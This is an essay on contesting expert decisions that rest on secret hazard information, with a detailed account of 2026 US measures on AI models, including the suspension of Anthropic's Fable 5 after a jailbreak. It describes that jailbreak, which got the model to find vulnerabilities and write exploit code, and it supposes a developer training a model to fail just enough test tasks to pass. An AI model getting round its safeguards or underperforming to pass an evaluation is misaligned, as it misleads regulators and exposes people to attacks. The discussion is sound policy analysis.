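# Contesting expert decisions that rest on secret hazard information

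## What does it take to contest an expert decision, and what does secrecy remove?

Governments leave many technical decisions to expert bodies such as regulators, security agencies and licensing boards. They may refuse a licence for a reactor, ban a chemical, freeze a person's assets or stop a company from releasing an AI model. These bodies usually publish their grounds, and the people affected can dispute them before a court or tribunal. Sometimes they withhold the grounds because the evidence is a state secret, would help someone cause harm if published, or belongs to a company. The people affected must then contest the decision without seeing the grounds for it.

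Contestation means challenging a decision before someone who can change it, on grounds the decider must answer. A hostile newspaper article or a letter the regulator is free to ignore does not meet this definition. Contestation depends on reason-giving, in which the decider states the rule, evidence and inference behind the decision. Without these, a challenger has nothing definite to argue against.

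### Why unelected experts owe reasons

The usual argument for giving power to unelected people starts from conflicts of interest. The political philosopher Philip Pettit (2004) points out in *Depoliticizing Democracy* that politicians who draw electoral boundaries have a personal stake in the result, and many countries have therefore given the job to independent commissions. Central banks set interest rates for a similar reason. Electing the experts would defeat the purpose, because, as Pettit (2024) notes in a lecture handout, it would introduce motives that may conflict with the role. He favours appointing them under transparent procedures, with a suitable brief and suitable checks.

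The checks matter because Pettit thinks the purpose of democracy is to prevent arbitrary government. A handout for another of his lectures, hosted by Colorado State University (2025), describes a government as arbitrary if it can impose laws and policies at its own will or judgment, whatever others want or think. Philosophers in the republican tradition, to which Pettit belongs, use the example of a slave with a kind master to show that good intentions don't stop power from being arbitrary. The slave suffers no cruelty, but everything still depends on the master's mood. By the same reasoning, a careful, well-meaning agency holds arbitrary power if nobody outside it can make it reconsider.

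Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, distinguishes two mistakes a government can make. It can overlook a policy that commonly accepted reasons would support. Elections guard against this because candidates compete to find such policies. It can also adopt a policy that serves only a faction or a group of insiders. To guard against this, citizens need to act like newspaper editors, who can send back what authors have written. Editors have influence even when they change nothing. They share responsibility for what they let through, and authors write more carefully because they know an editor can reject their work.

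Secrecy weakens each part of this arrangement. Citizens' silence doesn't show consent if they never saw the decision, and officials have less reason to fear an appeal if they know that nobody can examine the evidence on appeal. Pettit lists three preconditions for contestation by argument: a stock of reasons that everyone accepts as relevant, openness about what government does and how it justifies its actions, and enough trust in an impartial forum. A secret decision can meet the first condition, since hardly anyone denies that preventing cyberattacks is a public concern. But it fails the second, so contestation depends far more on trust in the forum.

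Pettit concedes that his defence of transferring power to appointed officials works only if democracy means government by publicly recognised reasons. If democracy instead means carrying out the people's collective will, every such transfer makes government less democratic, however good the appeals. But someone who rejects Pettit's view of democracy has, if anything, more cause to demand reasons from unelected experts, because those experts then lack even the partial legitimacy that he grants them.

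### What a challenger needs

In *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975), the American judge Henry Friendly gave a similar list of the elements of a fair procedure before a government agency. According to Ballotpedia's summary, they include an unbiased tribunal, notice of the proposed action and its grounds, a chance to argue against it, knowledge of the opposing evidence, and a decision based only on the evidence presented. To contest an expert decision about danger, a challenger needs notice, the rule applied, the evidence, a forum independent of the decider, and a remedy.

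Even large companies can lack notice of a decision. A US executive order on AI, published in June (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to run a classified process for assessing the hacking abilities of AI models and to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers may therefore never learn of them. A developer that learns of an assessment still cannot argue that its model falls outside the rule unless it knows what the rule is.

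An ordinary case about risk shows why people need the evidence to contest a decision. In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered the cases of three prisoners whom the Parole Board had refused an oral hearing. The file on one of them, James Reilly, recorded an attempted assault on staff, damage to prison property and possession of a knife. His solicitors replied that he had flicked a sock towards an officer, that the damaged property was a torn bed sheet, and that he had taken the knife from another prisoner to avoid an incident. They could offer these explanations only because they had the details of the allegations. If the Board had told Reilly only that he had a record of violence in custody, he could have done little more than deny it.

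The Board had refused hearings partly because it thought they would make no difference. The Osborn court called this reasoning circular, since a prisoner may need the hearing to show that he has a case. An agency reasons in the same circular way if it reads a secret file and concludes that no reply could have changed its mind. The court also held that the Board must not lean towards the official risk assessment over the prisoner's account. The concern was reasonable, since in 2009–10 the Board considered 12,388 cases of prisoners on fixed sentences who had been recalled to custody, and sent only 145 to an oral hearing.

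A remedy means that someone can set the decision aside or order a new one, though the challenger may still lose. When Reilly finally got his hearing in 2011, the Board again refused to release him. Two years later, the Supreme Court still held that the original refusal of a hearing had been unfair.

### Four jobs that reasons do

Giving reasons for a decision improves accuracy, deters abuse, guides future conduct, and acknowledges that the people affected are owed an answer. People arguing about secrecy often fail to distinguish these purposes, though a secret procedure may serve one well and another not at all.

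The accuracy and deterrence arguments for giving reasons depend on cause and effect. An official who must write out an inference may notice a gap in it, and one who expects a critical reader may hesitate to act on a grudge. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks (2020), in *Secret Reason-Giving*, accepts that public reasons can bring both benefits and asks what remains of them when only officials read the reasons. Many lawyers are more confident in these benefits than the evidence justifies. Stiglitz, in *Bureaucratic Reasoning*, observes that legal "realists" have long doubted whether public reasons work and that empirical study of official reason-giving remains surprisingly scarce. There is more research on judges, but Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, found no earlier study of whether giving reasons affects judges' willingness to depart from formal legal rules.

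The need for guidance has a different basis. The Osborn judgment quotes the European Court of Human Rights as saying that a norm counts as law only if it is precise enough "to enable the citizen to regulate his conduct". If the rule is secret, a company that learns only that its model was too dangerous does not know what to build next, even if the decision was sound.

English judges have for centuries used a story about Adam to show that a hearing has value apart from accuracy, and the Osborn court repeats it. God called on Adam to make his defence before passing sentence, although an omniscient judge could learn nothing from it. The hearing shows respect for a person who can explain himself. This argument is strong for a prisoner or someone on a sanctions list. It is weaker for a corporation, which has no dignity to injure, although its employees and customers may have a good deal at stake.

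The four jobs also need different readers. A competent outsider under a duty of confidence might catch an error or deter an abuse. That is the hope behind using special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent the excluded party's interests in closed hearings. Guidance works only if the company itself can read the rule, preferably before it acts. And if the decider owes someone an answer, nobody else can receive it for them.

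### Three kinds of secret

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous. A general idea can be hazardous too, because knowing that a fission bomb is possible helps a capable builder even without a blueprint. Drawing attention to published facts may also add to the risk, because it can show an adversary with many options which ones are worth pursuing.

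Information hazards can arise from military secrets that would strengthen an enemy or trade secrets that would help a competitor. "Hazard information" here means only information about a danger whose disclosure could help someone cause harm. A company's customer list can create an information hazard for the company without being hazard information.

In his work on information hazards, Bostrom considered only true information, but a secret file may be wrong, and calling it hazardous then protects the mistake from challenge. He also did not weigh the harms of disclosure against its benefits, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to release it. He warned that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary may infer that a concealed idea is valuable. For example, an unexplained ban on an AI model could draw attention to the ability that worried the regulator.

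Expert bodies withhold three kinds of material, which differ in who owns the secret, what harm disclosure would do and who can lift the protection.

| Kind of secret | Owner | Harm from disclosure | Who can lift the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified evaluation: a test whose method, threshold or result the state protects by law as a security secret | The state, usually through the agency that built the test | Developers could train models to the test; adversaries could learn what the state can detect | The agency that supplied the material, or a higher authority in the same state |
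| Dangerous technical detail, such as a working attack on unrepaired software | Often nobody; whoever discovers it holds it | Readers could use it directly | Any holder can publish it and nobody can recall it; a repair may make it harmless |
| Proprietary data, such as a model's design or a company's own test records | A company | Competitors could copy the product | The company by consent, or a court or legislature by compulsion |

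One document can contain material that is secret for three different reasons. A report on an AI model might describe a classified test, include an attack that the model wrote, and give details of how the company trained it. The company can waive secrecy only for the training details. The regulator may be unable to release the test even if it wants to, because under originator control, whoever supplied secret information decides who else may see it. An official who marks the whole report secret because of the attack code applies the strongest justification for secrecy to pages that have a weaker one.

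### A blocked model

An invented case can show which parts of a decision need protection. A regulator tests a new AI model on 200 secret hacking tasks and sets the limit at 50% solved. The model solves 124, or 62%, so the regulator blocks its release.

The decision has five parts. The rule bars the sale of any model that solves more than half of the tasks. The test consists of the tasks and the scoring method. The result is that the model solved 124 of the 200 tasks. From this the regulator infers that the model would help real attackers do serious damage, and it chooses a complete block as the remedy. A serious fault in any part can undermine the decision even if the other four are sound.

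The rule can be public while the test tasks stay secret. An attacker who knows that the limit is 50% learns nothing about breaking into a computer. A developer might train its model to fail just enough tasks to pass, but this would be much harder without access to the tasks. Companies also need to know the limit in order to plan.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test. Some tasks may involve unrepaired flaws, and if the tasks leak, later models may learn the answers in training, making the test useless. These reasons justify withholding the content of the tasks, but not how many there are, how many attempts the model had at each, what tools it could use, who checked the scoring, or how many tasks are near-copies of one another.

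With those details, the company could challenge the case for a block without seeing any of the tasks. If the 200 tasks are independent samples from a larger pool, the standard error of the score is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 69%, entirely above the limit. If the tasks are really 50 distinct problems in four versions each, and the model's success hardly varies between versions, the interval widens to roughly 49% to 75% and the case for a block is weaker.

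It could not prove scoring errors that way. To bring the score down to the limit, it would have to show that the regulator had wrongly marked 24 failures as successes. If the regulator instead dropped faulty tasks from the test, it would have to drop 48 solved tasks, leaving 76 solved out of 152. Someone has to look at the tasks to find such faults.

The total of 124 can be public, but the model's solutions can't be if they are working attacks, and a breakdown by type of target might show attackers where to concentrate. Unlike everyone else, the company already has the model and can run it on its own tasks.

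The inference to real harm rests mostly on ordinary argument, which outside specialists can debate without seeing the tasks. They can discuss whether the test systems had defenders watching them, as a bank's would, whether attackers could already do as much with models on the market, and who would have had access to this model. Secrecy is easier to justify where the regulator relies on intelligence about a particular group's plans, but even then only that premise needs to be secret, and specialists can still debate the rest of the reasoning.

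Almost nothing about the choice of remedy needs to be secret. Even if the regulator is right about every earlier link in its reasoning, the company can still argue that release to vetted security firms, or a three-month delay while software makers repair the flaws, would have prevented the harm at lower cost. To make that argument, the company needs to know which alternatives the regulator considered and why it rejected them.

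### Who is challenging

The regulated company has the most direct claim to notice and reasons, and it knows its own model better than the regulator does. But showing it the tasks is risky, because it could use them to train its next model. The company will also argue that a block was too strict, but it has no motive to complain that the regulator let a rival's dangerous model through.

That complaint would have to come from the public, which includes the hospitals and banks that attackers might target as well as the users who lose a product. Members of the public rarely receive individual notice, and they cannot all promise confidentiality, so what they can contest depends on what the regulator publishes. Pettit expected opposition parties and campaigning organisations to do much of the contesting for them. Those organisations also need published material, unless the regulator shares the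 secret with some of them and forbids them to repeat it to the people they represent.

Other states may object that the block denies their companies a useful tool, or that a model the regulator approved exposes them to attack. Pettit was hopeful that governments could challenge international bodies, because governments are few and powerful and can insist on transparency when they set up a body. He limited this claim to institutions that no country or group of countries dominates, which excludes a national regulator that relies on its own intelligence service. A foreign government may have no court to take its complaint to, and it may be among those from whom the regulator is keeping the tasks secret.

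## Which decisions about AI already rest on undisclosed evidence of danger?

In the summer of 2026 the US government made several decisions about AI models based on evidence it kept from the public. President Donald Trump's June executive order set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Officials told the government's own testing centre to stop publishing results. The Commerce Department barred foreigners from using the two newest models of Anthropic, a leading American AI company. Anthropic then switched them off for everyone. The amount officials disclosed varied considerably and did not correspond to how dangerous the information was.

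### The order and its secret threshold

Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It gives three departments 60 days to build the classified test and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic-intelligence service, makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The order does not make clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The Commerce Department's standards institute is consulted on the design of the test, but the order does not list it among those the director must consult on the threshold.

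The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model meets the designation, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early. The government's access lasts up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners, so it may begin much more than a month before the public launch. The choice of partners matters to people outside the AI industry because the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of such models. However, the order has no procedure for a hospital to ask why officials left it out.

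Two clauses limit the order's legal force. One provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The second limiting clause provides that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A developer can tell officials that it disagrees with a designation, but the order does not require them to answer. The Congressional Research Service pointed out to Congress in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order never defines "covered frontier model", and that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers do not take part.

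### A framework that outsiders cannot read

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went through the final text with companies the next day. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) lists Microsoft among them, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds Nvidia. Officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the document, Axios' September *Scoop* (2026) reported, so the companies have had to work from memory.

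The order classifies the test but not the framework. When asked about this, the White House official told Axios that unclassified material was not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. In that answer, the official claimed discretion over what to publish and identified no harm that publication would cause.

Some of the framework's reported contents might deserve protection. Axios' August *Scoop* (2026) described high-security storage for the models, limits on which government employees may use them, and logs of who does, and a thief could use the details. But the framework also reportedly defines which models it covers. It applies only to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, and it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Publishing that definition would help no attacker, and it would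 show developers how vague the rule is. One person familiar with the framework told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a frontier model when they were making one.

Companies outside the meeting have the most reason to complain, but they have the least information to base a complaint on. They can't tell whether the scheme covers their next model or what joining would cost them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who gets a head start, and quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to oversee AI so that the public can see and question its work. The administration had still not released the framework as of 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), and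 a freedom-of-information suit now seeks it.

### The testing centre stops publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models and has published some of its findings, including a 1 May report on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources as saying that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees.

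The Journal's headline linked the change to growing national-security concerns. One reasonable concern is that if CAISI kept publishing scores on hacking tasks while the NSA built a classified test of the same abilities, an adversary might work out from the public reports what the classified test measures.

In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and did not dispute the security concern, but asked officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His reasons had more to do with competition than accountability. He argued that open findings help American researchers and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid them.

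Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was more critical. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) on 13 August, he asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the blocking of the reports, the removal of documents about CAISI's testing agreements, and the loss of two CAISI directors since April. He also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study both and publish "as appropriate".

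The halt was not total. Khanna quotes a July assessment of the hacking abilities of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, in which CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Concern about hazard information does not explain why the public could read about hacking, where disclosure is riskiest, but not about propaganda, where it is hard to see how a published result would help anyone cause harm.

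Nobody had a clear right to the missing reports. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to models but did not provide for public transparency. Budd and Khanna could ask for reasons, but their letters could not compel officials to give any.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic says the US government and other testers tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

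*Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, by Sy and Hudgins, reported that on Friday 12 June Amazon's chief executive told White House officials that researchers had found a way past those safeguards. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

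News reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg reported that his letter gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that the letter warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Both reports can be right, because Lutnick named a danger that the export rules recognise but offered no evidence of it. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes, he did not identify the military uses he had in mind. He also cited a regulation about specific countries to justify a ban on the nationals of every country.

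In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safeguards. The method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had seen the method expose a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

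Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Two days later, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked what tests he had relied on, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade him to lift the ban. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary.

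Lutnick restored access in stages. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote on 26 June that suitable safeguards were in place and let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account of the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had not mentioned the exploit code on 12 June. It had since run the same tests on other models. Three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time,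 but it also interrupted more harmless coding work. Anthropic added that researchers at CAISI, a government body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is how the public learned of the government's evaluation.

While the ban was in force, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company did not want this arrangement to become long-term. OpenAI agreed to the request, so there was no order for anyone to challenge.

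### The argument for acting fast and in private

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest public defence of the directive, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. By his account, a highly credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the jailbreak, which made it possible to operate a "cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly used the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Anthropic's statement of 12 June does not mention such a request, and the House members asked Lutnick whether there had been one.

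The government can also answer Anthropic's comparison with other models. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of its abilities. An official could therefore accept that Amazon's researchers extracted nothing that weaker models couldn't produce, and still take their success as a warning that the safeguards might fail more seriously.

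This argument supports acting quickly. The model was already on sale, and weeks of public consultation would have left it available to the foreign users the government feared. Early publicity might also have sent people looking for the jailbreak before Anthropic could block it. Commerce already had a suitable procedure, the "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, though none was nearly as broad.

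The case for withholding the evidence from Anthropic is much weaker. The company already had the model, needed the details to fix it, and had within hours obtained what it believed was the report. Once Anthropic had shut the model off, the government could have given it a written statement of the evidence without exposing anyone to attack.

Officials have defended the quality of their evidence without showing it. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, denied that the decision rested on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. He said that CAISI, another part of the department, made such assessments. His account is plausible, since the government had tested Fable 5 before its launch. But Amazon's warning and Lutnick's letter came on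 the same day, and outsiders can't tell how much analysis took place in between.

That gap is more serious because there are reasons to suspect the government's motive. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the export ban. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that the directive was a punishment. But if officials had a technical reason to treat Anthropic differently, publishing even a short version of it would have been the easiest way to address that suspicion.

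### What anyone could dispute

The table sets out what became known about the five parts of each decision, and who learned it.

| Part | Designation as a "covered frontier model" | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive | Halt to CAISI's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | The threshold is secret; invited companies saw the framework's definition | Anthropic learned the legal provisions on 12 June, the public on 16 June; no technical limit | No published rule |
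| Test | Secret | Anthropic and some outside experts saw Amazon's report; the government's own evaluation stayed secret | No test reported |
| Result | Developers may receive it "as appropriate" | Anthropic heard it from officials, then published its own account | No result reported |
| Inference | Secret | A stated risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, without evidence | Security concerns, according to press reports |
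| Remedy | Public: early access for the government, by consent | Public the same day | Public through press reports |
| Open to dispute | The design of the scheme, but hardly any single designation | The legal basis, the comparison with other models, the breadth of the ban | Whether each kind of result needs secrecy |

Anthropic could contest far more than a company facing the NSA's test could, mainly because the evidence came from another company. Cybersecurity experts also read Amazon's report, and many told reporters that the government had overreacted. If the same finding had come from a classified test, Anthropic might have had no task to rerun on other models. Even with Amazon's report, Anthropic had no score or limit to dispute, and it couldn't examine the evaluation that Kessler described.

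People could criticize the breadth of the ban without seeing any secret evidence. A jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards does not explain a ban on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to vetted partners. The fear of diversion to foreign intelligence might explain it, but Lutnick gave no evidence for that concern. Rozenshtein also warned that restricting Anthropic's foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

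### The way to a court

A company that receives an arbitrary order from a US agency can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. But Congress exempted functions under the Export Control Reform Act, with two listed exceptions, from the APA's provisions on public notice and comment, hearings and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). An earlier export law had a similar exclusion. According to a study from the National Academies Press, critics wanted Congress to repeal it because they thought the Commerce Department sometimes acted arbitrarily.

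Federal appeals courts differ on how much judicial review of export controls remains. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had made Commerce's export-control functions "in effect, judicially unreviewable", according to the summary in Hall Approved's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit allowed a narrow exception for claims that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers, but such claims are hard to win. Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, asked the court to suspend its place on a trade blacklist and lost (Justia, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, 2022). FedEx lost a similar claim the same year, partly because the judges deferred to the executive on national security (Justia, *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, 2022).

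In an *ultra vires* claim, a judge decides whether Commerce had the power to issue such an order, and may never consider whether Fable 5 was dangerous. Anthropic would have had a serious argument that Commerce lacked that power. The regulations treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner as an export, but a customer who types a question and reads the reply never receives the model itself. Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce's earlier guidance excluded merely potential access, and that the bureau had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that a rival with enough of a model's answers can train a copy of it. Rozenshtein suggests another defence, that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed for cyberattacks. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access,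 because such controls had not traditionally covered it.

Anthropic had two other options in theory. It could apply for a licence, though the House members had to ask what criteria Commerce would use to grant one. It could also have brought a constitutional claim. Changji's owners had alleged a due process violation, but their appeal depended on the *ultra vires* argument, so the ruling did not settle what due process requires.

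Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge in Washington on 23 June to strike it down (The Next Web, 2026). Legion, a legal software company, had built its platform on Fable 5. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. The judge never ruled on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

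In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved Commerce's right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments on security and future releases. Legion's lawyers note in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer join the voluntary framework. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. A developer that refuses early access may therefore receive a letter like Anthropic's, and the courts would be no more likely to examine the evidence behind it.

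## Can reasons discipline a decision if the public never sees them?

When a court won't examine the evidence behind a decision, the officials who made it may still have written down their reasons for one another. Their file might contain a careful argument that a superior, a rival agency and a lawyer all tried to refute, or two paragraphs that nobody read. People disagree about how much even a careful file is worth. Some hold that secret reasons can never justify power over anyone. Others think such reasons restrain officials more than outsiders suppose. A third group would leave the matter to security experts who answer to elected politicians.

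### Reasons fit to publish

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the general policy behind it, is incompatible with being made public. Suppose a regulator's working policy is to find companies dangerous when they criticise the government. It could not announce that policy without provoking resistance that would defeat it, so the policy is unjust.

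Kant's test is less strict than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it is only a negative test, so a policy that passes may still be unjust. It also applies to the maxim behind an action, not to the action, so an official could openly defend a policy of keeping attacks secret while nobody can stop them, and then keep a particular attack secret.

Officials judge for themselves whether a policy could withstand publicity, and an imaginary public is easy to satisfy. The philosopher David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore thought the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity was to make it more likely that they would have to.

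In *Secret Law*, Manes (2018) lists rules that US officials made or reinterpreted in secret after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They covered warrantless surveillance, interrogation, the No-Fly List and the killing of suspected terrorists, including an American citizen in 2011. Manes argues that such rules threaten individual liberty, prevent democratic debate and weaken the separation of powers. Citizens can't tell what the limits of official power are, and one branch of government can't check law that another hides from it.

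A defender of secrecy can reply that authority doesn't work by persuading each person. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* approaches the problem through the "content-independent" character of political authority, the idea that a command binds people because of who issued it, not because of its merits. For example, a driver should stop at a red light even when the junction is empty. But the driver can see the light, and people who are obliged to obey a rule without knowing the reasons for it likewise need some way to tell that the rule exists and that its author had the right to make it.

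### Reasons that circulate inside government

In *Secret Reason-Giving*, Ashley Deeks compares giving secret reasons with giving none. Deeks almost always prefers public reasons and claims only that secret ones offer a "modest yet achievable" check on officials.

An official who has to write a justification must collect facts, look up the legal limits and show a draft to colleagues who may object. The finished document also affects later decisions. If a general released one high-profile detainee for stated reasons and then gave the opposite reasons in a similar case, officials in several departments would ask why. An official who reasons carelessly can miss a promotion. Officials also have to consider that a later administration may open the archive or somebody may leak the file. A former CIA lawyer described a "Washington Post test", which meant asking how the American public would view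 a covert programme if it leaked.

US law and policy already require officials to give secret reasons for many decisions. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves spying on suspected foreign agents inside the country, and a judge who refuses an application must give the reviewing court each reason in writing. A president who tells only a few members of Congress about a covert action must explain the restriction in writing. Under President Obama's guidance on strikes against terrorists, officials who proposed killing anyone other than an identified "high value" target had to explain why this was necessary. Since 2009, an agency that wants to keep evidence out of court as a state secret has had to tell the Justice Department what the information is, what harm disclosure would do and why that harm is likely.

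Deeks thinks officials in other agencies are the best substitute for a public audience, because they know the facts and often have rival interests. The history of the "torture memos" supports this. Justice Department lawyers approved harsh interrogation methods in secret opinions, and other officials relied on them for several years. Jack Goldsmith, who later ran the office that wrote them, decided in 2004 to withdraw the opinions and criticised their "unusual lack of care and sobriety". Mary DeRosa and Mitt Regan, whom Deeks cites, blame the poor reasoning partly on the exclusion of agencies that knew the subject. The written reasons gave Goldsmith something definite to reject, but interrogators had already used the methods.

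Reasons given only inside government can also become a formality. An official may justify classifying a document by citing only "section 1.4(b)". Lawyers from several agencies who review covert action together have sometimes agreed that a programme was lawful without agreeing why. Deeks also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that people criticise their own reasoning in advance when they don't know their audience's views, but shift towards those views when they know them. An official writing for one superior usually knows what the superior thinks. A duty to give secret reasons is therefore likely to help most when the readers disagree with one another and the writer can't predict all their views.

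### The case for deference

The political theorist Rahul Sagar provides some of the best arguments for American courts' deference to the executive on national security. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he argues that judges and lawmakers lack the relevant information and cannot determine what harm disclosure would cause. In a summary of one chapter, he points out that if a president withheld a document from Congress, an outside arbitrator would have to know whether the president was hiding wrongdoing or protecting a complex diplomatic manoeuvre from a talkative committee member.

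Sagar adds that many of these harms can't be estimated objectively. An arbitrator who values public participation will weigh them differently from one who puts security first. If the answer depends on values, it seems better for a politician voters can remove to decide than a judge or a panel of scientists.

This argument is strong when a decision depends on diplomacy or military plans, but weaker when the dispute is technical. A competent outsider who has the test can check, without any knowledge of foreign policy, whether an examiner marked failed attacks as successes.

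The argument about values also counts against the security experts. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) imagines the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) hiding a new virus to avoid a panic. Its scientists may know more than anyone about the medical risks, but they have no special skill in weighing those risks against everything else that matters to the public.

Elections are a poor way to control secret decisions. The legal scholar Glen Staszewski, whom Deeks cites, notes that voters would have to know about a decision, identify who made it and vote on that basis. Bringing politicians into the secret doesn't solve the problem, because it insulates them from public view too, as *Too Many Secrets?* argues. Politicians also make secret law. Rudesill's *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government* reports that Congress passed 68 statutes over 36 years that appear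 to give legal force to 94 classified documents. Most of the provisions concern funding for intelligence programmes, but some have clear implications for civil liberties.

### Approving the rules for keeping secrets

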